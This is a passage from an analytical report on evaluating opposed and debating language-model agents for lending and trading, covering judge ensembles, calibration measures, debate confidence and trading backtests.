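| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
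| One each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

The most varied group gained from debate on two of the three sets, but a single GPT-4o-mini beat it on all three, scoring 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2%. Replacing one of three Llamas with the weaker Mistral lowered the debate's results by 8 to 14 points.

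Variety among models can also help if their errors happen to point in opposite directions. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked four models from three companies to judge whether two customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On retail tasks, the first agent's true success rate was 9 points higher than the second's. Three of the judges put its lead at 11 to 21 points. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put the second agent 18 points ahead, apparently because it penalised the first agent for repeatedly breaking a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The official score ignored this rule.

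Combining the four judges gave a much better result than most of them achieved alone. When at least three had to accept a conversation, the estimated lead was within 0.5 points of the true lead for retail tasks and within 2.7 for airline tasks. But how well their errors cancelled out depended on the threshold. When only two had to accept, the retail error rose to 8.3 points. Li also chose these rules after seeing the results, so they may not work as well on new tasks.

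Designers of opposed agents hope for this effect, but nobody assigned these judges their slants, so the errors that cancelled out were ones the judges would have made anyway.

The cancellation failed on the second task, judging whether software patches fixed a reported fault. Two of the three judges in the main analysis typically accepted about 66% of the failed patches and the third accepted 40%. All three accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger coding agents. Comparisons between old and new versions of an agent were off by 3.8 points on average with a single judge, 4.3 with a majority vote, and 3.0 with an average of the judges' stated probabilities.

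A bank could test several models on past loans and pair one that tends to underestimate default with one that tends to overestimate it. It would have to keep checking them on new loans, because their error rates may differ from those on past loans. When Li measured the judges' error rates on an old version of a coding agent and used them to correct the new version's scores, the average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

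## Experiments on confidence and calibration

Accuracy scores count an answer as right or wrong regardless of how confident the agent was. A bank also needs to know how likely a borrower is to default, because it compares that probability with a cut-off when deciding whether to lend. A borrower with a default probability of 0.02 and one with a probability of 0.45 are both predicted to repay, but the bank should lend only to the first. Opposed agents could therefore improve or worsen a bank's decisions by changing the estimated probability, even if the predicted outcome stays the same.

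### Signed and unsigned error

Researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score or the expected calibration error, both described in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a paper on councils of language models with hostile members. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. To calculate the expected calibration error, testers group similar forecasts into bins and find the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it.

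Suppose 15 of 100 borrowers in a safer group default, and 25 of 100 in a riskier group. The table scores five forecasters, and identical forecasts go in the same bin. The signed error is the average forecast minus the overall default rate of 0.20, and the last column uses the neutral cut-off of 0.20.

| Forecaster | Safer group | Riskier group | Brier score | Calibration error | Signed error | Bank lends to |
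|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1575 | 0 | 0 | safer group |
| Optimistic | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.1611 | 0.06 | −0.06 | everyone |
| Pessimistic | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.1611 | 0.06 | +0.06 | nobody |
| Confused | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.1611 | 0.06 | 0 | riskier group |
| Same for all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0 | nobody |

The optimistic, pessimistic and confused forecasters get identical scores on both standard measures, yet the optimist leads the bank to lend to everyone, the pessimist to nobody, and the confused forecaster to exactly the wrong people. The scores are identical because the measures square each gap or drop its sign, so they don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The signed error separates the optimist from the pessimist but doesn't detect the confused forecaster's two mistakes, because they cancel out. A test of opposed agents therefore needs both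 signed and unsigned measures.

The Brier score also splits into parts, by a method that Murphy published in 1973. For the optimist,

0.1611 = 0.1600 + 0.0036 − 0.0025

The 0.1600 is the uncertainty in the outcomes, which no forecaster controls. The 0.0036 is the penalty for poor calibration (confusingly named "reliability"), and the 0.0025 is resolution, the credit for telling safer borrowers from riskier ones. Cancelling a uniform slant removes the calibration penalty but does not improve resolution.

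The forecaster that gives everyone 0.20 beats the optimist even though it uses no information about individual borrowers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports tests on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and warns that a constant forecast can score well when one outcome is much more common. If 2% of borrowers default, a system that always answers 0.02 has a Brier score of about 0.02.

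A bias in forecasts can also look like a loss of skill. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), asking a model for its reasons consistently raised its forecasts. The forecasts then scored worse, which the paper attributes to this increase, since most of the events didn't happen. The model also gave low probabilities both to events and to their opposites, the reverse of the inflation that Cho and Koshiyama found in most models. Writing a case for default may in itself shift a risk agent's estimate.

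### Confidence in winning

Opposed agents often state how sure they are, and a judge may take that as evidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured how this confidence changes when models debate sides assigned to them. They had ten models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, debate six policy motions, such as whether voters should be able to recall US state governors. Each model gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. It placed the first bet before seeing the other side's case.

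The study included 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. In one of these, the model knew only that its opponent was a copy. In another, it was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the last, both sides could see the bets.

| Set-up | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both sides above 75% at the end | Both above 50% |
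|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 100% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 95.0% |
| Copies told the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% | 61.7% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 93.3% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, and their average bet should be 50% at every stage, however unequal the models are. In debates between different models, the average bet was 23 points too high at the start and 33 points too high at the end.

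The paper's abstract reports that both sides finished above 75% in 61.7% of debates, but that figure covers only debates between different models. Across all 240 debates, the share was 32.5%. The text also reports that both sides finished above 50% in 61.7% of all debates. That figure omits debates in which one side finished between 51% and 75% and the other finished higher. Including them raises the share to 87.5%.

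The results also varied between models. About half of the rise in confidence among copies told that the odds were even came from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which started well below 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini started and ended every one of those debates at exactly 50%, so a model can avoid escalation, though it was common in this experiment.

The bets may not purely reflect the debaters' estimated chances of winning either. Taken literally, the betting rules gave a winner its own stake plus its opponent's, so a debater whose estimated chance of winning was even slightly above 50% would do best to bet everything. This incentive probably explains only a little of the excess. In debates between different models, when a model's private reasoning included a number, an AI evaluator judged that the bet matched it 91% of the time.

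More importantly for a lender, these bets measure confidence in winning a debate and don't directly measure confidence in any fact. The motions have no correct answer. A risk agent could be 85% sure of winning while its evidence supports only an 18% probability of default. A judge that mistook the first number for the second would refuse a sound loan. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check whether the more confident side tended to win, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time.

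College debaters in a 2007 study were also overconfident, putting their chances of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win, much like listing reasons against one's own answer, cut the rise in confidence in debates between copies from 11.1 points to 3.1. The average closing bet was still 70%, so the prompt mostly stopped confidence from growing and didn't remove the initial excess. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when it was really a copy, limited the rise to 6.7 points.

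### When agents agree

Agents that can change their minds face a different problem, because agreement itself makes them more confident. How much their confidence should rise depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose two agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds that a shared answer is right are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.90, about the level that Batra and colleagues found after debate, the probability is 81%.

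*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) recorded confidence in 10,112 debates about cause and effect. The questions came from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no problems whose answers follow from a stated causal model. Some concern what would have happened if the facts had been different. The debaters were two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size. One answered and gave its confidence, and the other looked for flaws, but neither had to defend a fixed side. If the second model agreed with the first, the debate ended. Otherwise, they exchanged up to two more messages.

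Debate raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. On 577 questions, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. A system that consulted a second agent only when the first was unsure would have missed these corrections and lost 5.7 points of accuracy. A loan analysis may therefore need a critic as much when the agent that wrote it is confident as when it is unsure.

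The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which of them was right. Before the debate, they were generally as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and their confidence never fell below 60% in either case. It rose sharply once they agreed. A model that gave up its answer often became more sure of its opponent's than it had been of its own, and a model that kept its answer lost no confidence under criticism. Models also switched answers more often when their opponent was more confident.

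Based on the published accuracy figures, the two models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer about 1,100 times, nearly twice as often as they corrected a confident error. Batra and colleagues' unanimous wrong answers show the same danger, but here the models also stated a higher probability for each wrong answer. The models' confidence started high partly because the prompts told the first speaker to be confident. Vamosi and Forkert didn't test the debates without that instruction, and used only one pair of models.

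### Debates that exchange confidence

If stated confidence did track correctness, agents could use it to decide whose answer to adopt. Lin and Hooi (2025) built a system called ConfMAD to try this in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. Two different models each give their reasoning, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, then read each other's responses and revise their own twice. The score is either written by the model or calculated from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer.

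Before the agents see these scores, a separate step corrects them using other questions with known answers. One method, Platt scaling, fits the curve

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*As* + *B*))

where *s* is the raw score and *A* and *B* come from the known answers. If a model is right 75% of the time when it states 90%, and 65% of the time when it states 80%, the curve turns its 90% into 75% and its 80% into 65%. The other agent might then see a 75 instead of a 90 and hold on to its own answer.

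The table gives accuracy when GPT-4o-mini debated a partner. In the forced opposition column, one agent had to oppose the other's answer and a moderator decided. The last column uses stated confidence corrected by Platt scaling.

| Partner | Questions | Better model alone | Forced opposition | Ordinary debate | Debate with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Long arithmetic | 62.8% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
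| Llama-3.1-70B | Mixed reasoning | 71.8% | 65.4% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Exam knowledge | 82.0% | 74.7% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mathematics | 60.0% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4 | Long arithmetic | 76.0% | 59.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4 | Mixed reasoning | 71.8% | 66.9% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Phi-4 | Exam knowledge | 78.2% | 76.6% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4 | Mathematics | 73.0% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

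Adding confidence to ordinary debate raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points in every row. Part of that gain comes from how ConfMAD settles disagreements that remain between two agents after the debate. It takes the more confident agent's answer, whereas ordinary debate chooses between the two at random. But the agents' own final answers also became more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 6 points, so the exchange itself must have helped.

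Forced opposition did worse than ordinary debate in seven of the eight comparisons. Lin and Hooi found that the opposing agent gave wrong answers even to questions it could answer correctly alone, and then defended them stubbornly. A risk agent that has to argue against every loan is in much the same position.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, train models to state their confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence. Before scaling, the reward for confidence is the logarithm of the stated confidence if the answer is right and the logarithm of one minus that confidence if it is wrong. A model that states 90% therefore loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, it loses 0.98 on average by stating 90% and 0.67 by stating 60%, so it learns to state 60%. A second reward, for correct answers, teaches it when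 to trust the other agents.

Their theory starts from Choi and colleagues' model, in which debate leaves the average belief in the right answer unchanged. Suppose an agent has 6 of its 10 units of belief on the right answer and reads five answers, three of them right. If the right answers are given with more confidence, so that each adds 0.8 units while each wrong one adds 0.4, the agent's belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 8.4/13.2, or 0.64. If the weights are reversed, its belief falls to 7.2/12.8, or 0.56. Sharing confidence therefore improves a debate only if agents are more confident when they are right, and does harm if they are more confident when they are wrong.

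Zhu and colleagues also generate more answers than the debate needs and start it with a set that has as many different answers as possible, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. Their proof that this helps assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it begins with more distinct answers. That won't always hold, since the varied panel in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* began with more right answers available and still made worse decisions. With both changes, their debates beat ordinary debate and majority voting on all six sets of reasoning questions.

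Neither method can easily correct agents whose confidence comes from their instructions. Platt scaling can lower scores that are always too high, but if an agent is equally confident in right and wrong answers, as Vamosi and Forkert's models nearly were, the corrected scores will be almost the same for every answer. If a prompt makes the risk agent sound 90% sure about every loan, its confidence can't help the judge identify the bad ones.

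Confidence in a correct answer may not stop a minority from yielding to the majority. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, correct minorities readily gave way even when they had started out more confident than the wrong ones.

### The judge's final probability

Very few experiments have compared a judge's probability estimates, before and after it hears both sides, with what later happened. This comparison would show whether opposed agents correct errors or merely cancel out each other's slants.

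*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Debate lowered the judges' Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.272 to 0.231, while a single adviser raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the judges began slightly worse than that, and those who heard only one adviser ended far worse. Those judges had become overconfident, especially at the higher levels of confidence.

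Some of the improvement from debate reflects more correct answers. If every judge had stated the group's average accuracy, the score would have been about 0.233 before debate and 0.210 after. The real scores were worse than these by 0.039 and 0.021, so the judges' confidence fit the facts better after debate, though stating the average would still have scored better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, too, people's high-confidence judgements were more reliable after a debate, and people who began with low confidence gained more from it.

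These claims were already true or false when people judged them, whereas a loan forecast concerns something that hasn't happened yet. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) set out a procedure for arguing about forecasts. Someone proposes a change to the current forecast, and people or AI agents argue about it, vote on the arguments and give their own forecasts. The procedure blocks any forecast that doesn't fit the participant's own arguments and votes. For example, a participant who accepted every argument for a higher default risk shouldn't be able to lower their estimate. *ARGORA* (2026), a system for structured argument among language models, cites a 2025 paper by Görür, Rago and Toni that also applies argumentation to forecasting.

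Most experiments on forecasting with several agents use consensus debate, or no debate at all. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested several methods on 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving each the same documents. A single GPT-5.4-mini agent with a plain prompt had a Brier score of 0.201 and picked the right outcome 66.7% of the time. A standard debate among three copies raised accuracy to 73.9%, but the Brier score was 0.202. The debaters' mistakes must have been more extreme, because the score didn't improve even though they were right more often. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have considered the debate a clear success.

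Li and colleagues' own method gives all three agents the most relevant half of the documents and divides the rest among them, so each has something to tell the others. The method scored 0.178 with 77.9% accuracy. The final forecast gives more weight to agents whose probabilities are further from 50%, which is reasonable here because accuracy rose from 63% for the least extreme quarter of forecasts to 95% for the most extreme quarter. Preventing the agents from sharing their reasons raised the score to 0.211.

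The benefit of dividing the documents is less certain than these figures suggest. Over three runs, the same method averaged 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009), while a version that gave every agent all the documents scored 0.193. But dividing the documents suits an opposed pair, since a bank could give its risk agent court records and its reward agent order books, so that each had facts the other lacked.

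In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) split the Brier score into its parts. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions and gave it access to past prices but not web search. The table shows four of their five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration penalty | Resolution credit | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
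| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Three agents that criticise one another | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Three agents that continue until they agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

Mutual criticism left calibration unchanged and made the forecasts slightly worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so this is weak evidence at most. The market price alone scored 0.152, better than every arrangement.

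*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an alternative to assigning agents sides or seeking consensus. Several agents search for information and make forecasts independently, and a supervisor then looks for points where their reasoning differs. These disagreements arise from the evidence, so no agent has to invent an objection. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds mixed evidence for forecasting agents overall. It warns that gains may come from better searches, prompts or ways of combining forecasts, and that removing the language model sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it.

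A lender could run the missing experiment on its own records by giving a judge the same loan files in three versions: alone, with two neutral analyses, and with a risk case and a reward case. Without the neutral analyses, any gain from the opposed cases could be due to the extra reading. The lender would record the judge's estimated probability of default for each version and compare it with whether the borrowers defaulted.

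A lender relying on the Brier score would need a larger sample than most of these studies used. In the example at the start of this section, the optimist's score was only 0.0036 worse than the accurate forecaster's, although the optimist's forecasts led the bank to lend to 100 people it should have refused. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 1,400 loans, whereas the signed error would reveal the same slant with about 340.

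## Trading simulations and market records

Trading agents are quick to test because a trader knows within days whether a stock went up, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In a backtest, researchers give the agents the prices and news from some past period, let them buy and sell, and work out what the trades would have earned. Profit alone is a poor measure of judgement because it also depends on how much risk the agents took and whether the market was rising.

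### Measures of return and risk

The Sharpe ratio compares a portfolio's return with how much that return varies:

Sharpe ratio = (*R* − *R*₀) / *σ*

Here *R* is the portfolio's average return, *R*₀ is the return on safe government bills, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the portfolio's returns, or volatility. If a portfolio returns 10% a year with a volatility of 15% while bills pay 4%, its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4)/15, or 0.40. The Sortino ratio is similar but counts only the variation that comes from losses.

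Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, drops to 90 and recovers to 130 has a maximum drawdown of 25%, although it ends with a profit.

If the investor in the example moves half the money into bills, the return falls to 7% and the volatility to 7.5%, so the Sharpe ratio is still 0.40. But if the stocks then fall by 20%, the portfolio falls by only about 10%. A smaller drawdown may therefore mean only that the investor has become more cautious, like a bank that lowers its cut-off. A higher Sharpe ratio is better evidence of good choices, though luck can raise it too.

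### Bulls, bears and risk reviewers

TradingAgents, which Xiao and colleagues released in December 2024, has agents with opposing roles argue at two stages. Four analyst agents write reports on a company's accounts, the mood on social media, the news and price patterns. A bull and a bear researcher read these reports and debate, and a facilitator picks the stronger case. A trader agent then proposes a trade. Three reviewers, one risk-seeking, one neutral and one cautious, discuss how to adjust it, and a fund manager agent makes the final decision.

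In terms of the loan example, the bull and the bear argue about the estimate, while the reviewers argue about the cut-off. This design is sensible because anyone reading the log can see whether the estimate or the cut-off changed. But the bull and the bear work from the same four reports, so any errors in those reports affect both.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on prices from 1 January to 29 March 2024. The table compares its results with those of buying and holding each stock.

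| Stock | Return: hold | Return: TradingAgents | Sharpe: hold | Sharpe: TradingAgents | Drawdown: hold | Drawdown: TradingAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.2% | 26.6% | −1.29 | 8.21 | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| Alphabet | 7.8% | 24.4% | 1.35 | 6.39 | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Amazon | 17.1% | 23.2% | 3.53 | 5.60 | 3.8% | 2.1% |

Xiao and colleagues call a Sharpe ratio above 3 excellent and say that their highest one exceeded what they expected. They checked the calculation and concluded that the ratio was so high because the system had few setbacks in those months. They kept the test short because each prediction took 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools.

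The paper by Xiao and colleagues also contains inconsistencies. A gain of 26.6% in three months would compound to about 157% a year, but the results table gives Apple's annual return as 30.5%. The first version gave the simulation period as June to November 2024, although its price data and charts covered January to March.

Three months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that the 95% interval for a trading agent's ratio was typically 3.9 units wide after about a year. After three months, it would be about twice as wide. The system's lead over holding Amazon, 5.60 against 3.53, is small by comparison, although some of the noise cancels because both results come from the same stock. The Apple result is harder to attribute to noise in a single test.

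The TradingAgents result is easier to explain if the researchers tried several versions and reported the best. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make twelve versions of one agent. If none of the twelve had any skill and their results were independent, the best would still have, on average, a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 over a year or 3.3 over three months. Nothing in the TradingAgents paper suggests that this happened, but Xu and colleagues found no account in it of how the final version was chosen, why it used those stocks, what trading cost, or what the models might have remembered about the period.

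Even if the profits were real, they wouldn't show that the debate caused them. The main results compare the full system with holding the stock and with four mechanical trading rules, but not with a version without the bull and bear agents or with a single language model given the same reports. Xiao and colleagues credit the debate with improving performance, but the improvement could have come from the four analysts or the underlying model.

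Xu and colleagues cite a later reproduction by Ye and colleagues, who ran TradingAgents on five stocks for a year. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after. The published details are too limited to recompute these ratios, but the ratios are much closer to those of an ordinary portfolio.

Other trading systems have similar gaps. FinCon, from 2024, organises its agents as analysts under a manager and gives them written feedback on past results. It considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the combined training and test periods, so its choice of stocks depended partly on news that hadn't yet appeared when the test began. FinMem, an agent with an adjustable appetite for risk, used the setting that earned the most during the test. That is a poor way to choose a risk setting, because a bold one will earn the most whenever the test covers a rising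 market.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaAgents, a 2025 system in which agents pick stocks together under different risk constraints. The risk attitude is set for the whole team, so the results provide little evidence about an argument between a bold agent and a cautious one.

### Better arguments without better portfolios

Huang and colleagues, at Stanford, ran the kind of controlled comparison that TradingAgents lacks. Their agents used a written summary of the previous quarter to divide money among 3 to 35 stocks on the first day of a quarter, and held the portfolio until the quarter ended. The largest experiments covered 35 such scenarios between late 2021 and 2025. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5-mini.

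Each agent specialised in an area such as the wider economy ("macro"), company value, price patterns ("technical") or avoiding losses ("risk"). The agents proposed portfolios, criticised one another's proposals and revised their own. A judge or a plain average then produced the final portfolio. No agent in the main experiments was assigned to argue for gains, so the risk agent had no true opposite.

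A separate model, GPT-5, graded the agents' reasoning from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and claims about cause and effect. Across 210 runs, the average grade had a correlation of only 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio (*p* = 0.29) and 0.03 with the return (*p* = 0.70). Some quarters are good for every portfolio, which could hide a real effect, so Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same scenario. Differences in the grade still had almost no correlation with differences in the Sharpe ratio (−0.02).

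One weakness of this test is that the grades hardly varied. They averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it would have been hard to tell good runs from bad ones even if the grades were useful. But stricter prompts had already raised the average from 0.72 to 0.84, a much larger change, without consistently raising returns. The average rose mainly because the grade for use of evidence went from 0.51 to 0.85, while the grade for logic fell slightly.

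Huang and colleagues offer two explanations that matter when judging opposed agents. The first is that the grades measure whether an argument is coherent, and a coherent argument can still be wrong. The second is that the agents used only public information, which other investors had probably already acted on. A strong case for buying Apple after good earnings is of little use if the price has already risen. This second explanation applies less to a bank, whose loan files contain facts that no market has priced.

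Debate portfolios also did worse than the simple rule of putting the same amount into every stock on the list. They beat equal weighting in 33% of 455 runs, including 245 from an earlier experiment, and in about 35% of the 210 runs with graded reasoning. In those 210 runs, equal weighting returned an average of 4.5% a quarter, while the debate portfolios returned 1.5% to 2.5%, depending on the experiment. Many runs repeated the same scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than 455 separate tests would provide, but equal weighting did better in every experiment.

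### Convergence and the limit on revisions

The agents tended to give up their positions after criticism. In a five-round debate, four agents first proposed holding between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. By the last round, they all proposed between 55% and 61%. Every agent was then more cautious than the most cautious one had been at the start, so the group had moved well past a compromise between the opening proposals.

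Huang and colleagues suggest this is because an argument for holding cash is hard to fault, even when cash is unlikely to earn the best return for its risk. This could be a serious problem for opposed agents, because a reward agent has to defend a specific prediction, whereas a risk agent can usually find something that might go wrong. A judge that picks the argument with fewer flaws may lean towards caution in every case.

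To measure how far the agents had converged, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two portfolios *P* and *Q* whose average is *M*, it is

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

where the sums run over everything the portfolios could hold. Identical portfolios have a divergence of zero. Suppose the macro agent wants 80% in stocks and 20% in cash, and the technical agent wants 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.086. If they revise their stock holdings to 70% and 50%, it falls to 0.021, about a quarter of what it was.

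The average holding is still 60% after this revision, but it changes if one agent moves much further than the other. If the macro agent stays at 80% and the technical agent moves up to 75%, the average rises to 77.5% and little of the technical agent's original view remains. Huang and colleagues often saw the technical agent give way to the macro agent like this.

To keep these two agents from converging in debates, the system made them revise again with new instructions whenever their divergence after a revision fell below 80% of its original value. Gentle instructions to stay independent had no measurable effect. A strict instruction that limited changes to 10% of the portfolio raised the average Sharpe ratio by 0.14, from 0.50 to 0.64 (*p* = 0.028, 95% interval for the gain 0.02 to 0.27). The Sortino ratio rose by 0.25 (*p* = 0.026), and the return rose by 0.8 points a quarter (*p* = 0.052).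 Drawdown barely changed, so the gain didn't come from greater caution.

This result is encouraging but fragile. The researchers tested three interventions on at least four measures each, or at least twelve comparisons. If no intervention worked and twelve comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one reaching *p* = 0.028 would be about 29%. The measures overlap, so the real chance is lower, but even with only one measure in each of three experiments it would be 8%. Neither figure accounts for the gentler instructions that failed.

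The effect also disappeared when Huang and colleagues added a risk agent to the pair. The system intervened in 97% of those debates, but the Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.04 (*p* = 0.53). Huang and colleagues argue that the limit had worked by protecting the technical agent's separate signal. If so, the result supports protecting agents that use different information or detect different patterns, in line with the theory of ensemble diversity. It doesn't show that two agents with the same evidence and opposite instructions should be protected in the same way.

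Even with the limit, the two debaters reached a Sharpe ratio of only 0.64, while a single agent with a basic prompt reached 1.00 on the same 35 scenarios. Much of the gain from the limit may therefore have only recovered some of the performance lost through the debate.

Another intervention made agents revise again when their claims about cause and effect scored badly. The scores improved, but the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.09 (*p* = 0.22). Price patterns can be useful without a causal explanation, so this requirement may have led the technical agent to discard its best evidence.

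Using models from different companies didn't reliably stop the agents from converging either. In one scenario from the 2022 inflation shock, set-ups with different mixes of models produced the same portfolio, which lost 19.4%. However, the results of the small experiments with mixed models need some caution. One experiment lists a worst return of −70% and a worst drawdown of 16%, but a portfolio can't lose 70% without a drawdown at least that large.

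In *Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Alpha Discovery*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Kumar studied the opposite policy, using mechanisms that combine the views of many types of AI investor, reward consensus and penalise disagreement. Kumar measured success by the correlation between the predicted ranking of stocks and their actual ranking over the next ten days. With 64 agents, a simple baseline scored 0.033, while more elaborate versions scored 0.023 and 0.021. In a single run with 512 agents, the elaborate version scored 0.044 and the baseline 0.033.

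This offers only slight support for protecting disagreement. The baseline's uncertainty was 0.010, as large as its lead, and the comparison was between simpler and more elaborate mechanisms. Kumar also found large differences between repeated runs and warns against drawing conclusions from a single run.

### Lower risk from holding cash

Huang and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainly with managing risk. Average maximum drawdown fell from 9.7% with a single agent to 5.3% with a three-agent debate, while the average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.35 to 0.76. But these averages cover only three scenarios, and the standard error of the higher Sharpe ratio was 0.48.

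The experiments on 35 scenarios are more informative. In the table, the "causal" prompt instructs agents to give causes, weigh their assumptions and keep to their specialism. The "strict" prompt adds a rigid format for claims and evidence.

| Set-up | Return per quarter | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Cash held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, basic prompt | 4.29% | 1.00 | 9.84% | 8.3% |
| Three agents averaged, basic prompt | 4.16% | 0.99 | 9.60% | 8.1% |
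| Three agents averaged, causal prompt | 4.63% | 1.07 | 9.33% | 7.5% |
| Three agents averaged, strict prompt | 4.08% | 1.04 | 8.29% | 17.0% |
| Three agents in debate, causal prompt | 4.47% | 1.01 | 8.88% | 12.6% |
| The same debate, with retries for agents that gave in too easily | 4.31% | 1.03 | 8.64% | 13.8% |

With the causal prompt, debate lowered the drawdown from 9.33% to 8.88% and the share of the portfolio in stocks from 92.5% to 87.4%. If drawdown shrinks in proportion to the amount invested, the extra cash alone would have lowered it to 8.81%, slightly below the actual result. The same calculation gives 8.70% for the debate with retries and 8.37% for the strict prompt, both within 0.1 percentage points of the actual results.

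The debate's lower risk therefore seems to reflect greater caution. Its Sharpe ratio was slightly below that of a simple average of the same agents' portfolios, so there is no sign that it led to better stock choices. An investor could have lowered risk without a debate by averaging the agents' portfolios and moving 5% of the money into cash.

Wang's experiments on single agents lead to a similar conclusion. One set of prompts gave GPT-5.6 Luna four risk rules: a maximum holding in any one stock, a cash reserve in uncertain markets, automatic sales after an 8% loss, and a preference for stocks in a rising trend. Other prompts only told it to keep a fixed share of its money in cash. The table shows the average changes over six pairs of runs, in percentage points.

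| Prompt | Money in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return in 2022 | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four risk rules | −28.1 | −8.0 | +12.6 | −25.5 |
| Always 30% in cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | +11.9 | −21.4 |
| Always 50% in cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | +24.3 | −24.8 |

All three prompts helped in the falling market of 2022 and hurt in 2020, when prices crashed and then recovered. Testing the risk rules only in 2022 would have made them look excellent. None of the prompts improved the choice of stocks. In an earlier pilot with three models, the same four rules raised the average return by 7.3 points, but they lowered it by 7.5 points in this experiment. Neither change was statistically significant.

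A fair test of a risk agent therefore needs a comparison with a single agent that holds the same amount of cash. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell a useful warning from a general reluctance to invest.

### Memory and late news in a backtest

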